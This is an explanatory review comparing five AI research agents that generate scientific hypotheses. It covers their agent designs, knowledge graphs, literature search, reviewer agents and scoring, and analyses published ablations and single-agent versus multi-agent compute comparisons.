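# Comparing AI research agents by feature: multiple agents, tools, literature search, reviewers and scoring

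## The systems and the six features on which they are compared

A hypothesis-generating system is a computer program that takes a scientific question and returns statements that researchers could test by experiment. The goal predates present-day AI. Work on "literature-based discovery", which goes back to a 1986 paper by Don Swanson, looks for unnoticed relationships between concepts, such as a disease and a compound that might treat it. Early programs extracted concepts from papers and predicted which pairs were related. Newer ones use large language models and can write out a hypothesis in prose, with a proposed mechanism and sometimes a plan for testing it.

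The usual argument for building these systems is that far more papers are published than anyone can follow. *ResearchAgent* (Baek, Jauhar and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of more than 7 million academic papers a year. Depending on the system, the user supplies a paragraph describing a research goal, a topic of a few words, a single published paper, or only a pair of entities such as a gene and a disease. The output ranges from one sentence to a research proposal with methods and experiments.

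*BIODISCO* (Ke, George and colleagues, August 2025) introduced one such system, BioDisco, and compared it in an appendix table with four others: Google's Co-Scientist, Intelliscope, SciAgents and ResearchAgent. The table's six rows are multiple agents, tool use, knowledge graph, search, reviewer and scoring. Several of these terms have looser and stricter meanings, which a worked example makes easier to follow.

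### One hypothesis from start to finish

Ke and colleagues describe a BioDisco run that began with the words "Role of GPR153 in vascular injury and disease". GPR153 is a gene for a receptor, a protein that lets a cell respond to outside signals. Vascular injury is damage to a blood vessel.

Every step of the run depends on a language model, which takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces another. Its parameters usually stay fixed after training, so a developer changes its behaviour mainly by changing the text it is given. Baek and colleagues write a call to the model as *y* = LLM(*T*(*x*)), where *x* is the input, *y* is the output, and *T* is a prompt template, a set of standing instructions into which the program inserts *x*.

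An agent is a language model with a role, a set of instructions and sometimes access to other software, whose output drives the next step of the program. A multi-agent system passes work between several agents, which can all use the same model. BioDisco's agents normally all run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and in ResearchAgent the agents that criticise an idea use different templates from the agent that wrote it. Some definitions are narrower. The survey *Large Language Model Agent* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as perceiving an environment, reasoning about goals and executing actions. *Introduction*, a chapter on the subject from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reserves "agentic" for systems in which the order of steps is not fixed in advance. BioDisco only partly meets this definition, because its agents work in a set order but one of them chooses which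 evidence to fetch next.

A tool is outside software that an agent can call. In the GPR153 run, the first agent, Background, called PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and summarized the results. This is live literature search, meaning the system searches while it is running, so the results can include papers newer than the model's training data. A later search in the same run found a 2025 paper on GPR153, although GPT-4.1's training data end in June 2024.

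Next, an agent named Explorer queried a knowledge graph, a stored network of entities joined by labelled relations. One link it retrieved connects GPR153 to another protein, CEBPB, and is labelled as a relation between two proteins. BioDisco's graph, PrimeKG, dates from April 2022, so later discoveries have to come from the literature search or from the model itself.

The Scientist agent used the summary and the graph to hypothesize that activating GPR153 in the muscle cells of a vessel wall makes inflammatory genes more active through the YAP/TAZ signalling pathway. This would promote new tissue growth inside the vessel after an injury.

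An agent named Critic then gave the hypothesis 4 out of 5 for novelty, 5 for relevance, 4 for significance and 4 for verifiability, for a total of 17 out of 20. The Reviewer agent objected that the text did not explain how GPR153 acts on the pathway, and requested another query to the graph. A Refiner agent rewrote the hypothesis with CEBPB as the missing step, and the Critic raised the total to 19. In the general sense, a reviewer agent is any agent that criticises a hypothesis produced by another agent, so both Critic and Reviewer qualify. Scoring means giving hypotheses numbers that the program uses to decide which ones to keep, revise or show to the user. The cycle of criticism and rewriting is a refinement loop, which BioDisco runs up to three times.

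The scores in this run call for some caution. The Critic credited the link between GPR153 and YAP/TAZ as new, although the Background agent's summary, which the Critic receives with the hypothesis, had already listed YAP/TAZ among the pathways that GPR153 affects. The total of 19 is therefore one language model's high rating of the text, and such a rating can miss information in the model's own input.

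### The five systems

Google announced Co-Scientist on 19 February 2025, in Gottweis and Natarajan's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (2025). A *Nature* paper, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues' *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), followed on 19 May 2026. The system runs on Google's Gemini models. Users state a research goal in ordinary language, with optional preferences and constraints, and can steer the work by chat as it runs. The system returns hypotheses and experimental protocols with citations. Google presents it as general-purpose, but the laboratory tests in the *Nature* paper all concern biomedicine: drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, treatment targets for liver fibrosis, and the transfer of genes between bacteria that underlies antimicrobial resistance.

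In May 2026 Google began to open Hypothesis Generation, an experimental tool built on Co-Scientist, to individual researchers who register their interest, according to Kohli and Matias in *Gemini for Science*. Organisations including Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories have had a preview of an enterprise version, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026).

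*Automating AI Discovery for Biomedicine Through Knowledge Graphs And LLM Agents* (Aamer and three colleagues, 2025) describes Intelliscope, which serves only biomedicine. The user names two biomedical entities, and the program searches a knowledge graph for the most relevant pathway between them, a chain of intermediate entities and relations. A group of agents then extracts supporting facts from the literature and designs what the developers call "AI predictors" for understanding the pathway. The other four systems produce output closer to a plain hypothesis. The name Intelliscope strictly refers to the web dashboard through which the developers offer the framework to researchers worldwide.

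SciAgents is a materials science system that Alireza Ghafarollahi and Markus Buehler built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and published in *Advanced Materials* in December 2024. They used a generative model to turn about 1,000 papers on biological materials into a knowledge graph, as MIT's *Need a research hypothesis?* (2024) reports. The system starts from a pair of keywords or a random part of the graph and produces a research proposal with likely findings, a guess at the mechanism, and suggested experiments and simulations. Given "silk" and "energy intensive", it proposed combining silk with dandelion pigments to make a stronger material that takes less energy to process. The developers released open-source details of their approach with a preprint, and hundreds of people have since contacted them about using it.

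ResearchAgent is the oldest of the five systems. Baek and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST, Microsoft Research and DeepAuto.ai first posted it in April 2024. The user supplies one published paper, the "core paper", and the program adds papers that cite it or that it cites, along with related concepts from other work. A language model then generates a problem from this literature, a method from the problem and the literature, and an experiment design from all three, so a weak problem will affect both the method and the design. The system is open to any discipline, though its developers expect it to suit theoretical sciences less well, because proofs matter more there than experiments. The code is public.

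BioDisco is the newest system and probably the easiest to try. Its developers work at the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence and three German universities. The user enters a biomedical topic or a few keywords and receives the highest-scoring hypotheses with their scores and supporting evidence. Each hypothesis is usually one long sentence. BioDisco is a Python package that installs with one command and runs on an ordinary server. Users can substitute their own language model or knowledge graph. With GPT-4.1, generating one hypothesis costs about 7 US cents and takes two to three minutes.

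### Systems that also run the experiments

All five systems stop at a proposal, but others also carry out the research. The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, develops an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts a full paper. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites later work of this kind, including a second version of The AI Scientist and a 2026 system, AutoResearchClaw, subtitled "fully autonomous research from idea to paper".

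The border is not always clear. *Nature* published the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin, FutureHouse's system for experimental biology, in the same week. Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), describes both as systems that propose experiments, interpret the results and refine their hypotheses accordingly. However, the Co-Scientist outputs that Gottweis and colleagues set out to validate were hypotheses and research proposals, and the validation took place in laboratories.

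This difference affects how the quality of an idea can be judged. A program that writes and runs its own code gets a result against which the idea can be checked. A hypothesis about blood vessels stays untested until someone does the laboratory work, and Ke and colleagues did none for BioDisco's hypotheses. Buehler argues that because experiments are slow and expensive, the software should select and improve ideas as far as it can beforehand. The six features are different ways of doing this.

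### The six features

The caption of the BioDisco table briefly defines each feature. The right-hand column below gives the corresponding part of the GPR153 run.

| Feature | Definition in the caption | In the GPR153 run |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent | "multiple agents" | Background, Explorer, Scientist, Critic, Reviewer and Refiner |
| Tool use | "use of external tools" | Calls to PubMed and to the graph |
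| Knowledge graph | "knowledge graph integration" | Links around GPR153 in PrimeKG |
| Search | "ability (dynamically) to search academic literature" | Queries to PubMed |
| Reviewer | "presence of a 'reviewer' agent critically appraising outputs" | The objection that a mechanism was missing |
| Scoring | "refinement of hypotheses based on explicit numerical scoring" | 17 out of 20, followed by a rewrite |

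These definitions overlap. BioDisco's tools are its interfaces to the graph and to the literature, so the same software counts both as a tool and as a graph or a search. Two definitions are also narrower than their row names. Search has to be live. According to a note in the caption, ResearchAgent builds its graph from academic data but does not query a live search service. Scoring, as the caption defines it, has to feed into refinement, so a program that used scores only to choose which hypotheses to show would not meet the definition.

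Ke and colleagues compared their own system, BioDisco, with four others, and only BioDisco has a tick in every row. The choice of rows made that likely, because four of the six features appear in their main claim to novelty, which is that BioDisco was, to their knowledge, the first system to combine graph queries, literature search, reviewer agents and numerical scoring in one feedback loop. The table leaves out qualities that other developers emphasise, such as the scientist's ability to steer Co-Scientist during a run.

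A tick also shows only that a component exists. Ke and colleagues tested BioDisco against reduced versions of itself, but they did not run the five systems side by side and leave a direct comparison to future work. It is therefore still unclear whether each feature improves the hypotheses, and how anyone could tell, since a good hypothesis is by definition one that nobody has tested yet.

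## How the work is divided among several agents

"Multi-agent" is the only feature ticked for all five systems in the BioDisco table. The systems differ most in their control flow, meaning what determines which agent runs next and what text it receives. In ResearchAgent and BioDisco, most of this is fixed in advance. In Co-Scientist, an agent decides it during the run. SciAgents has two versions, one of each kind.

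### Systems that follow a set order

ResearchAgent, by Baek and colleagues, has the shortest sequence. It calls a language model three times in succession, with a different prompt template each time, to write the problem, the method and the experiment design. Fifteen other agents then critique the idea, five for each part. Each of the five applies a different criterion, such as the originality of the problem or the reproducibility of the experiment. The writing model then revises its text in response to their comments. In the main experiments, the writer and the critics all ran on the same version of GPT-4, from November 2023.

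BioDisco has a longer sequence with a few branches. The Scientist writes up to three hypotheses at once, and each goes through its own loop of Critic, Reviewer and Refiner. After every round, a decision module compares the Critic's total score with a threshold. A hypothesis with a high total can leave the loop early, and the program drops one that keeps scoring badly.

The Reviewer has the most freedom in this design, but its output is limited to three lines: which sources to query (the graph, PubMed or the original background), how many links deep to search the graph, and which kinds of relation to follow. Under the prompt's rules, it should query the graph when novelty is low, PubMed when verifiability is low, and the background when relevance is low. Ke and colleagues also describe a Planner agent that coordinates the whole process, passes results between agents and decides when to stop.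 However, the prompt they publish for it only requests a numbered research plan, so ordinary program code probably enforces the order of the steps.

Intelliscope also seems to work in set stages. Before the agents begin, the graph search picks the pathway they will work on. But in BioDisco, the Scientist receives a larger piece of the graph and chooses which links to build on.

### SciAgents with and without a script

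Both versions of SciAgents start from a path through the knowledge graph that connects two concepts. In the scripted version, an agent called Ontologist defines the concepts on the path and the relations between them. Scientist 1 turns these into a research proposal, Scientist 2 expands the proposal, and a Critic reviews it and suggests improvements. The order never changes, so the program behaves consistently from run to run.

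The second version has no script, and the agents' interactions adapt to the state of the work. It also has more agents. One of them, a Planner, draws up a research plan and distributes the tasks, according to a reading-group summary by the company CloudWalk (2025).

A flexible team can return to a weak point or skip a step that a topic does not need, but a scripted team is easier to study because a developer can remove one agent, keep the rest of the sequence the same and compare the results. In a flexible team, removing an agent may also change which other agents run and how often, so it is harder to tell what caused a difference in quality. In *SciAgents*, Ghafarollahi and Buehler (2024) support their design with case studies and liken it to the "swarm of intelligence" found in biological systems. Case studies can show that a team produces interesting proposals, but not whether a single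 model would have produced them too.

### Co-Scientist's task queue

Co-Scientist has the most elaborate control flow of the five. It first converts the scientist's request into a "research plan configuration", a structured record of preferences, constraints and criteria for judging hypotheses (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Towards an AI co-scientist*, 2025 preprint). The preprint's running example is a request for a new hypothesis about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control movement.

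The Supervisor agent then fills a queue with tasks. Worker processes take tasks from the queue and run the specialised agent that each task requires. They work asynchronously, so one worker can review an old hypothesis while another writes a new one. There are six specialised agents:

| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Generation | Searches the web and writes the first hypotheses, partly by simulating debates among experts |
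| Reflection | Reviews hypotheses for correctness, quality and novelty |
| Ranking | Runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs |
| Proximity | Measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps to remove duplicates and arrange the tournament |
| Evolution | Writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the leading ones |
| Meta-review | Summarizes recurring points from the reviews and debates, and writes the overview for the scientist |

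The Supervisor decides how much work each agent gets. It periodically computes how many hypotheses exist, how many still need a review and how far the tournament has progressed. It also compares how well new ideas from Generation and reworked ideas from Evolution perform. It uses these statistics to set a weight for each agent, then draws the next tasks according to those weights. For instance, if Evolution's hypotheses are winning, Evolution can get more of the computing time. The same statistics determine when the run ends. The program regularly saves its state to a persistent memory so that later rounds can build on earlier results and a run can restart after a failure.

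The system carries text forward from one round to the next and doesn't change the underlying model's parameters. The Meta-review agent writes feedback that applies to all the agents, and the program appends it to their prompts in the next round. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for existing drugs that might treat ALS. If 90% of reviews correctly notice that a candidate drug has trouble crossing from the blood into the brain, the Meta-review agent can list the problem, and every later review should then check for it.

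A mistaken criticism could spread in the same way, or steer all the agents towards a narrow set of ideas. To reduce this risk, the developers made the Generation agent use the feedback selectively, so that it does not overfit to the reviews. They also let the scientist intervene at any point by adding a hypothesis, reviewing one or changing the goal.

### Whether one model in several roles is a team

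In the preprint, all of Co-Scientist's agents ran on Gemini 2.0, and BioDisco's agents normally all run on GPT-4.1. Whether such a system has several agents or is one model responding to its own output depends on the definition of an agent.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines single-agent and multi-agent systems. In a single-agent system, one instance of a model controls the whole loop of observing, planning and acting. It is still a single agent if it uses tools or criticises its own work. A multi-agent system has several agents that communicate through messages, a shared memory or a coordinator. Each agent has four components: a reasoning policy (usually the language model), a set of possible actions, a memory, and a rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed. Two agents on the same model, as in most of the teams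 that Kim and colleagues tested, share only the reasoning policy.

By this standard, Co-Scientist is a multi-agent system because its workers run concurrently and share a memory. Its Generation agent also simulates debates, but it writes every side itself, so the debaters don't count as separate agents. ResearchAgent is less clearly a multi-agent system. A single agent could do its three writing steps, so the case for calling it multi-agent depends on its 15 critics, each of which has its own prompt.

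BioDisco qualifies because its agents receive different information. The Scientist works from the background summary and the Explorer's extract from the graph. The Critic receives the summary, the hypothesis and the relevant papers, but not the extract. This separation can help, since a critic that has not followed the reasoning behind a hypothesis may find it easier to reject. But because the Critic lacks the extract and its prompt defines novelty as ideas "not present in the background", it can score a connection copied from the graph as new. In the GPR153 run, the Critic raised the novelty score from 4 to 5 after the Refiner had added CEBPB, although the graph extract already linked that protein to GPR153.

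Agents that run on the same model share its knowledge, even when their prompts differ. If GPT-4.1 has learned a false claim about a protein, the Scientist may assert it and the Critic may accept it. The little evidence available on mixing different models, the obvious remedy, is discouraging. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing task. Teams with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model. Those without a coordinator gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member.

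### BioDisco with parts removed

The best evidence on dividing the work within these five systems comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes components to measure what they contributed. Ke and colleagues gave 100 topics, ranging from oncology to ageing, to five configurations based on GPT-4.1, and collected one hypothesis per topic from each:

- a single model with a prompt and nothing else;
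- the agents, without tools or refinement;
- the agents with PubMed and the knowledge graph, without refinement;
- the agents with refinement, without PubMed or the graph;
- the full BioDisco system.

A language model acting as judge then compared pairs of hypotheses from different configurations, choosing a winner or declaring a tie on novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability. A Bradley–Terry model used the results to estimate each configuration's strength, with a margin of uncertainty.

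The full system clearly ranked first on novelty and significance, and the single model ranked last. Dividing the work among agents improved on the single model, and tools and refinement each improved the results further, with tools helping more. On relevance and verifiability, the margins of uncertainty overlapped, so there was no clear winner. The single model may even have been the most relevant, perhaps because it had no outside information and stayed close to the user's words.

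Ke and colleagues also had a judge score each hypothesis individually. Their text gives the scale as 1 to 5, but the judge's prompt sets it at 0 to 3, which fits the results better. The table shows the average scores and the cost of generating one hypothesis, though there is no published cost for the single model.

| Configuration | Novelty | Relevance | Significance | Verifiability | Overall | Cost (US$) |
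|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4.1 | 1.38 | 3.00 | 1.89 | 2.82 | 2.27 | – |
| Agents only | 2.06 | 3.00 | 2.48 | 2.70 | 2.56 | 0.004 |
| Agents and tools | 2.43 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.46 | 2.60 | 0.017 |
| Agents and refinement | 2.46 | 2.99 | 2.50 | 2.44 | 2.60 | 0.019 |
| Full BioDisco | 2.54 | 2.99 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.66 | 0.071 |

About three quarters of the overall gain, 0.29 points out of 0.39, came from the first step, which still costs less than half a cent per hypothesis. The later steps added 0.10 points and multiplied the cost by 18. Ke and colleagues argue that separate scores miss subtle differences that a direct comparison can pick up. This is plausible, because relevance scores, for example, were at or near the maximum in every configuration and could not have shown an improvement. Verifiability was highest for the single model. The developers suggest that novelty and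 verifiability may conflict, because ideas that are hard to test are less likely to have been tested already.

Ke and colleagues take the large first step as a sign that "role-based reasoning alone" is beneficial. But this configuration had no literature search, graph or refinement loop, so much of what remained was instructions. The Scientist's prompt requires a hypothesis that extends current knowledge with a novel insight, recommends verbs that describe mechanisms, and includes good and bad examples. The developers print the prompts for all their agents but none for the single model. If the single model had a plainer prompt, some of the gain came from better instructions, which one model could follow just as well. Because the judge applied the same four criteria as BioDisco's own Critic, the scores also favour versions that revise their hypotheses to satisfy the Critic.

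### What one model could do with the same money

The five configurations also used very different numbers of tokens. The full system used about 77,000 per hypothesis on average, and the agents without tools or refinement used about 1,700. Language models often give better answers when they can produce more text or make more attempts, which is called scaling test-time compute. The full system may therefore have done better because it used more tokens, whether or not the work was divided.

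A budget-matched control would give a single GPT-4.1 agent the same 7.1 cents, which it could spend on more attempts. At 0.4 cents each, the price of the cheapest team, that would pay for about 17 hypotheses, less the cost of choosing the best one. This would test whether evidence and revision help more than extra attempts.

Another way to test whether separate roles help BioDisco is to compare it with a single agent that has access to PubMed and the graph, and that drafts, criticises, searches and revises in one continuous context until its budget runs out. The two systems would differ mainly in whether they have separate roles, so if BioDisco did better, the reason would be the division of work. If the single agent did equally well, the roles would be little more than a convenient way to organise the program. The published ablation can't answer this question because every configuration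 with tools or refinement already uses several agents.

Seven cents is trivial compared with the price of a laboratory experiment, so a biologist who only wants a good hypothesis has little reason to economise. The control matters for explaining where the improvement comes from, and it would matter more for a system like Co-Scientist, which depends on long runs.

Co-Scientist's developers, Gottweis and colleagues, compared it with single models in their *Nature* paper. They entered hypotheses from several models into Co-Scientist's own tournament, on 15 research goals that biomedical experts had set. Co-Scientist eventually pulled well ahead, but two of the reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using much less computing power. Because the computing budgets were unequal here too, the comparison doesn't show how well those models would have done with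 as much computation as Co-Scientist.

The same paper includes an ablation of the agents, which the developers believe confirms that the multi-agent architecture is important. In their main examples, access to search stopped the Reflection agent from accepting implausible hypotheses as novel, a debate prompt made the Ranking agent more reliable, and the Evolution agent's revisions improved quality. These are good reasons to keep search, debate and revision, but a single agent could in principle do all three.

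Related work has the same gap. *GraphAgents* (2026) introduces a multi-agent system that looks for substitutes for PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals under regulatory scrutiny. In its ablations, the full team outperformed "single-shot prompting", in which a model gets one prompt and gives one answer. This is a weak baseline for a team that can search for evidence and traverse a knowledge graph.

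### Single agents and teams at equal compute

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, carried out the kind of comparison that is missing for hypothesis generators. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools, task prompts and computing budget for single agents and teams. This produced 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. There were four team designs:

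- independent: the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them;
- centralized: a coordinator distributes the work and checks the results;
- decentralized: the agents debate with one another until they reach a consensus;
- hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, which can also exchange messages directly.

Averaged over all the benchmarks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied very widely between tasks. The table shows the share of tasks the single agent completed, then the relative change for the best and worst team designs.

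| Benchmark task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
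| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

How well each task divides into separate jobs explains the two extremes. To assess a company, one agent can read its regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent has to do these jobs in turn and runs out of budget before it has covered them properly. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a strict order. The teams invented separate jobs, such as researching a recipe that any agent could look up immediately, and used up their budget on messages about them.

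The independent teams had the lowest success rate overall, at 37.0% compared with 46.6% for single agents. Running several copies of a model is therefore not enough if nothing checks or compares their work. The independent design had no selection step, so this result is not evidence against generating many hypotheses with one model and keeping the best.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make results worse. The rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 further cases. The statistical evidence for it is weaker, because the key term in their model is no longer significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks, and they report the pattern as a tendency rather than a confirmed effect.

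The budgets may not have been equal. They were matched on "reasoning tokens", at about 4,800 per attempt, but the hybrid teams achieved only a fifth as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the single agents, despite having almost the same success rate. If that measure counts every token, the teams used considerably more in total, and correcting for this would make the results less favourable to them.

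Larger teams also need more coordination. In the same experiments, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with 7 for a single agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a November study of teams that build web applications, found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, though total token use kept rising as the team grew. Neither result applies directly to ResearchAgent, because its 15 critics apply separate criteria and report to one writer. They should need far less coordination than a group in which every agent debates with every other.

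These findings may not apply to scientific hypotheses, because none of the six benchmarks involves writing one, and all of them have results that can be checked by a program or against a set answer. If the findings do apply, a team should help most where the work splits into independent parts. Co-Scientist's queue has many such parts, since its workers can explore and review different hypotheses at the same time. BioDisco's refinement loop has fewer, because each revision depends on the criticism before it. This would favour Co-Scientist's design, but nobody has tested the prediction.

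Kim and colleagues mainly varied how the agents communicate. They treat specialisation, meaning different instructions and expertise for each agent, as a separate question, but it is most of what makes BioDisco, ResearchAgent and the scripted version of SciAgents multi-agent. The strongest models in the study, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old, and BioDisco's GPT-4.1 is older. If teams help less as single agents improve, as the 45% rule implies, the advantage that BioDisco's agents had over a single GPT-4.1 may be smaller with a current model.

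## Knowledge graphs as a source of hypotheses

Agents that run on the same model start from the same knowledge, so they often need outside input to combine ideas in unusual ways. In four of the five systems, part of that input comes from a prebuilt network of entities. Co-Scientist searches the web instead. The other four differ in what the network contains and in how they select the small part that the language model reads.

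### From papers to a graph to a hypothesis

A knowledge graph consists of triples, each holding two entities and the relation between them, such as "gene A encodes protein B". The toy graph below has six entities and six triples, taken from four imaginary papers. Its links involving silk follow an example in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Generative Knowledge Extraction* (Buehler, 2024).

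| Entity | Relation | Entity | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | encodes | Protein B | 1 |
| Protein B | forms | Silk fibre | 1 |
| Silk fibre | supports | Wound healing | 2 |
| Acidity | changes the shape of | Protein B | 3 |
| Acidity | slows | Bacterial growth | 4 |
| Bacterial growth | delays | Wound healing | 4 |

No single paper connects gene A with wound healing, but a program can link them through the first three triples. A language model can then turn this path into a hypothesis, for instance that altering gene A would produce silk that works better as a wound dressing. Swanson's literature-based discovery used the same reasoning. A second path, one link longer, goes from gene A through protein B, acidity and bacterial growth to wound healing. It leads to a less obvious hypothesis, that a version of protein B that keeps its shape in acid might make a dressing for the acidic conditions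 that slow bacteria down.

Buehler writes the rule behind such paths as (A → B) ∧ (B → C) ⇒ (A → C). The conclusion means only that A and C are connected, not that A causes C. The second route, for example, follows one link backwards, from protein B to the acidity that affects it. The language model supplies a mechanism that the graph cannot confirm.

One way to build a real graph is to extract it from papers with language models. Buehler split 1,000 papers on biological materials into chunks, then used the models to condense the chunks into summaries and the summaries into triples. The combined triples formed a graph of 12,319 nodes and 15,752 links. This method is fast and works in any field, but it leaves the model much freedom in what it counts as an entity or a relation.

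*SenescenceBioKG* (2026), which covers biomaterials aimed at ageing cells, describes a stricter procedure. Its developers defined 14 types of entity and 12 permitted relations, such as TARGETS and SUPPRESSES, with rules about which types each relation could join. They merged two names only if they referred to the same scientific entity, and they classified the science by hand. This should produce cleaner links, but with more labour and less variety.

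A third method is to merge databases that experts already maintain. Chandak, Huang and Zitnik built PrimeKG, the graph BioDisco uses, from 20 biomedical resources. It has about 129,000 nodes and 4 million relations among diseases, genes, drugs and other entities.

### Why SciAgents takes the long way round

SciAgents uses a graph from Buehler's earlier project. CloudWalk reports that the graph has more than 33,000 nodes and almost 49,000 links. These figures are over twice those in Buehler's own paper, so the two counts probably describe different versions.

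According to the notes that Ghafarollahi and Buehler published with their code, the agents first turn the path between two concepts into seven short items, including a hypothesis, a mechanism and a comparison with existing materials. Separate prompts then expand each item. For "silk" and "energy-intensive", this produced an 8,100-word document. The predicted strength was up to 1.5 gigapascals, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for ordinary silk, and the predicted energy use was about 30% lower. A chain of concepts is unlikely to contain such figures, so they are probably the language model's own estimates.

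SciAgents samples the path at random, and for silk this brought in many more concepts than the shortest path did. In Buehler's 2024 graph, half of the nodes have at most one link and the best-connected node has 171, so short paths tend to pass through the same few hubs. Random sampling can also produce a new hypothesis on each run, whereas the shortest path usually stays the same.

Short paths may also contain little that is new. *MOLIERE* (2017), which describes an earlier hypothesis generator, notes that a shortest path made only of links from an established medical vocabulary would be limited to known information. Its graph is designed so that paths between indirectly related keywords also pass through other kinds of node.

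*GraphAgents*, which comes from Buehler's group, contains a practical example. The system was looking for a PFAS-free material for medical tubing, and the shortest paths gave it statements such as "adhesion affects mechanical properties" and "friction coefficient changes to friction coefficient". The developers found that these hollow links could limit the reasoning of the agent that writes the hypothesis. They tried three alternatives:

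- taking the five shortest paths between each pair of concepts instead of one;
- following one branch up to five nodes deep before turning back;
- forcing every path through a concept that the user has chosen.

Each method led the system to propose a different material. With the single shortest path, it proposed polylactic acid, a biodegradable plastic, reinforced with cellulose fibres. With five paths, it proposed polyurethane with cellulose crystals and a coating of alumina particles, which the developers considered a richer and better-grounded idea. When they required every path to pass through silk, the search succeeded for only 13 of 91 pairs of concepts, and the system proposed a silk composite. The preference for longer paths is based on how the proposals read, since the paper includes no laboratory tests of these materials and its ablation used the shortest path throughout.

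Longer paths are also more likely to contain errors. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) cites a correctness of 83.1% for KARMA, a program that uses nine agents to extract knowledge from PubMed articles. If each link had that chance of being right, independently of the others, all the links would be correct in 57% of three-link paths but only 23% of eight-link paths. An agent might notice a false link, but in SciAgents the Ontologist's job is to explain the relations on the path, and a fluent explanation could make a false relation more convincing.

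### Intelliscope and BioDisco start from the user's question

In Intelliscope, the user names two concepts and the program looks for the most relevant route between them, so the result depends heavily on how it measures relevance. In the toy graph, a user who entered gene A and wound healing would probably get the route through silk fibre, which is easier to defend and less surprising than the route through acidity. Intelliscope suits a biologist who already suspects a connection and wants a mechanism for it. SciAgents is better suited to someone who has no specific question yet.

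BioDisco needs only a topic, and its search through PrimeKG has four steps, as Ke and colleagues describe:

1. An agent supplies keywords and a summary of the background.
2. A model trained on biomedical text converts the keywords into embeddings, lists of numbers that place terms with similar meanings close together. The program uses these to find the matching nodes, then filters the nodes for relevance to the context.
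3. The program sends a query to the database that holds the graph. The query returns direct links and chains of several links, and the agents can adjust its depth and the types of relation it follows.
4. The program summarizes the result and converts it into plain text for the other agents.

Matching by embedding helps because a user may write "heart attack" where the graph has "myocardial infarction". Retrieving a neighbourhood instead of a single path gives the Scientist more to choose from, though not all of it is useful. The first query for GPR153 and vascular injury returned several genes, but also acamprosate, a drug for alcohol dependence, and camptodactyly, a condition that leaves a finger permanently bent.

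Later queries in the same run added detail to the hypothesis without adding much support. The first revision added the protein CEBPB. Another query returned NRF1 and CD7, among others, and the final hypothesis described a "CEBPB-mediated network" that combines NRF1 and CD7 with two more proteins in the muscle cells of the vessel wall. CD7 is best known as a surface protein of T cells, a type of immune cell. A link labelled "protein_protein" doesn't record the type of cell in which two proteins interact or what one does to the other, so the language model had to supply both. The Critic's total score stayed at 19 out of 20 from the first revision to the last, even though the hypothesis now depended on several more unproven connections.

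### Citations and shared concepts in ResearchAgent

ResearchAgent uses two networks. The first is a citation graph, in which the nodes are papers and the links are citations. A model cannot read the whole literature at once, so the program keeps only the neighbours whose abstracts are most similar to the core paper's. The core papers in Baek and colleagues' experiments had an average of 87 references.

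Papers that cite one another often belong to the same field, which limits the range of ideas they can suggest. The second network, the entity store, is meant to bring in concepts from other fields. Baek and colleagues used a program to identify named concepts in the titles and abstracts of 50,091 papers, a set made up of papers from May to December 2023 and their references. They then counted how often each pair of concepts appeared in the same paper. Because the links are unlabelled counts, the store can show that "database" and "medicine" often occur together, but not how they are related.

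Let *E* be the set of entities in the core paper and its selected neighbours. The program looks for *k* entities outside *E* that are most probable given *E*. With Bayes' rule, and on the assumption that entities occur independently, each candidate *e* gets the score

score(*e*) = *P*(*e*) × ∏ *P*(*e*ⱼ | *e*), multiplied over every *e*ⱼ in *E*.

Here *P*(*e*) reflects how common the candidate is, and *P*(*e*ⱼ | *e*) is the probability of finding *e*ⱼ in a paper that contains the candidate. Suppose *E* has two entities and the store covers 1,000 papers. "Database" appears in 100 of them, 20 of which also contain the first entity and 10 the second, so "Database" scores 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002. "CRISPR", a gene-editing method, appears in only 20 papers, but 10 of these contain the first entity and 8 the second. It scores 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.004 and ranks higher than "Database" because its closer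 association with the two entities outweighs its rarity.

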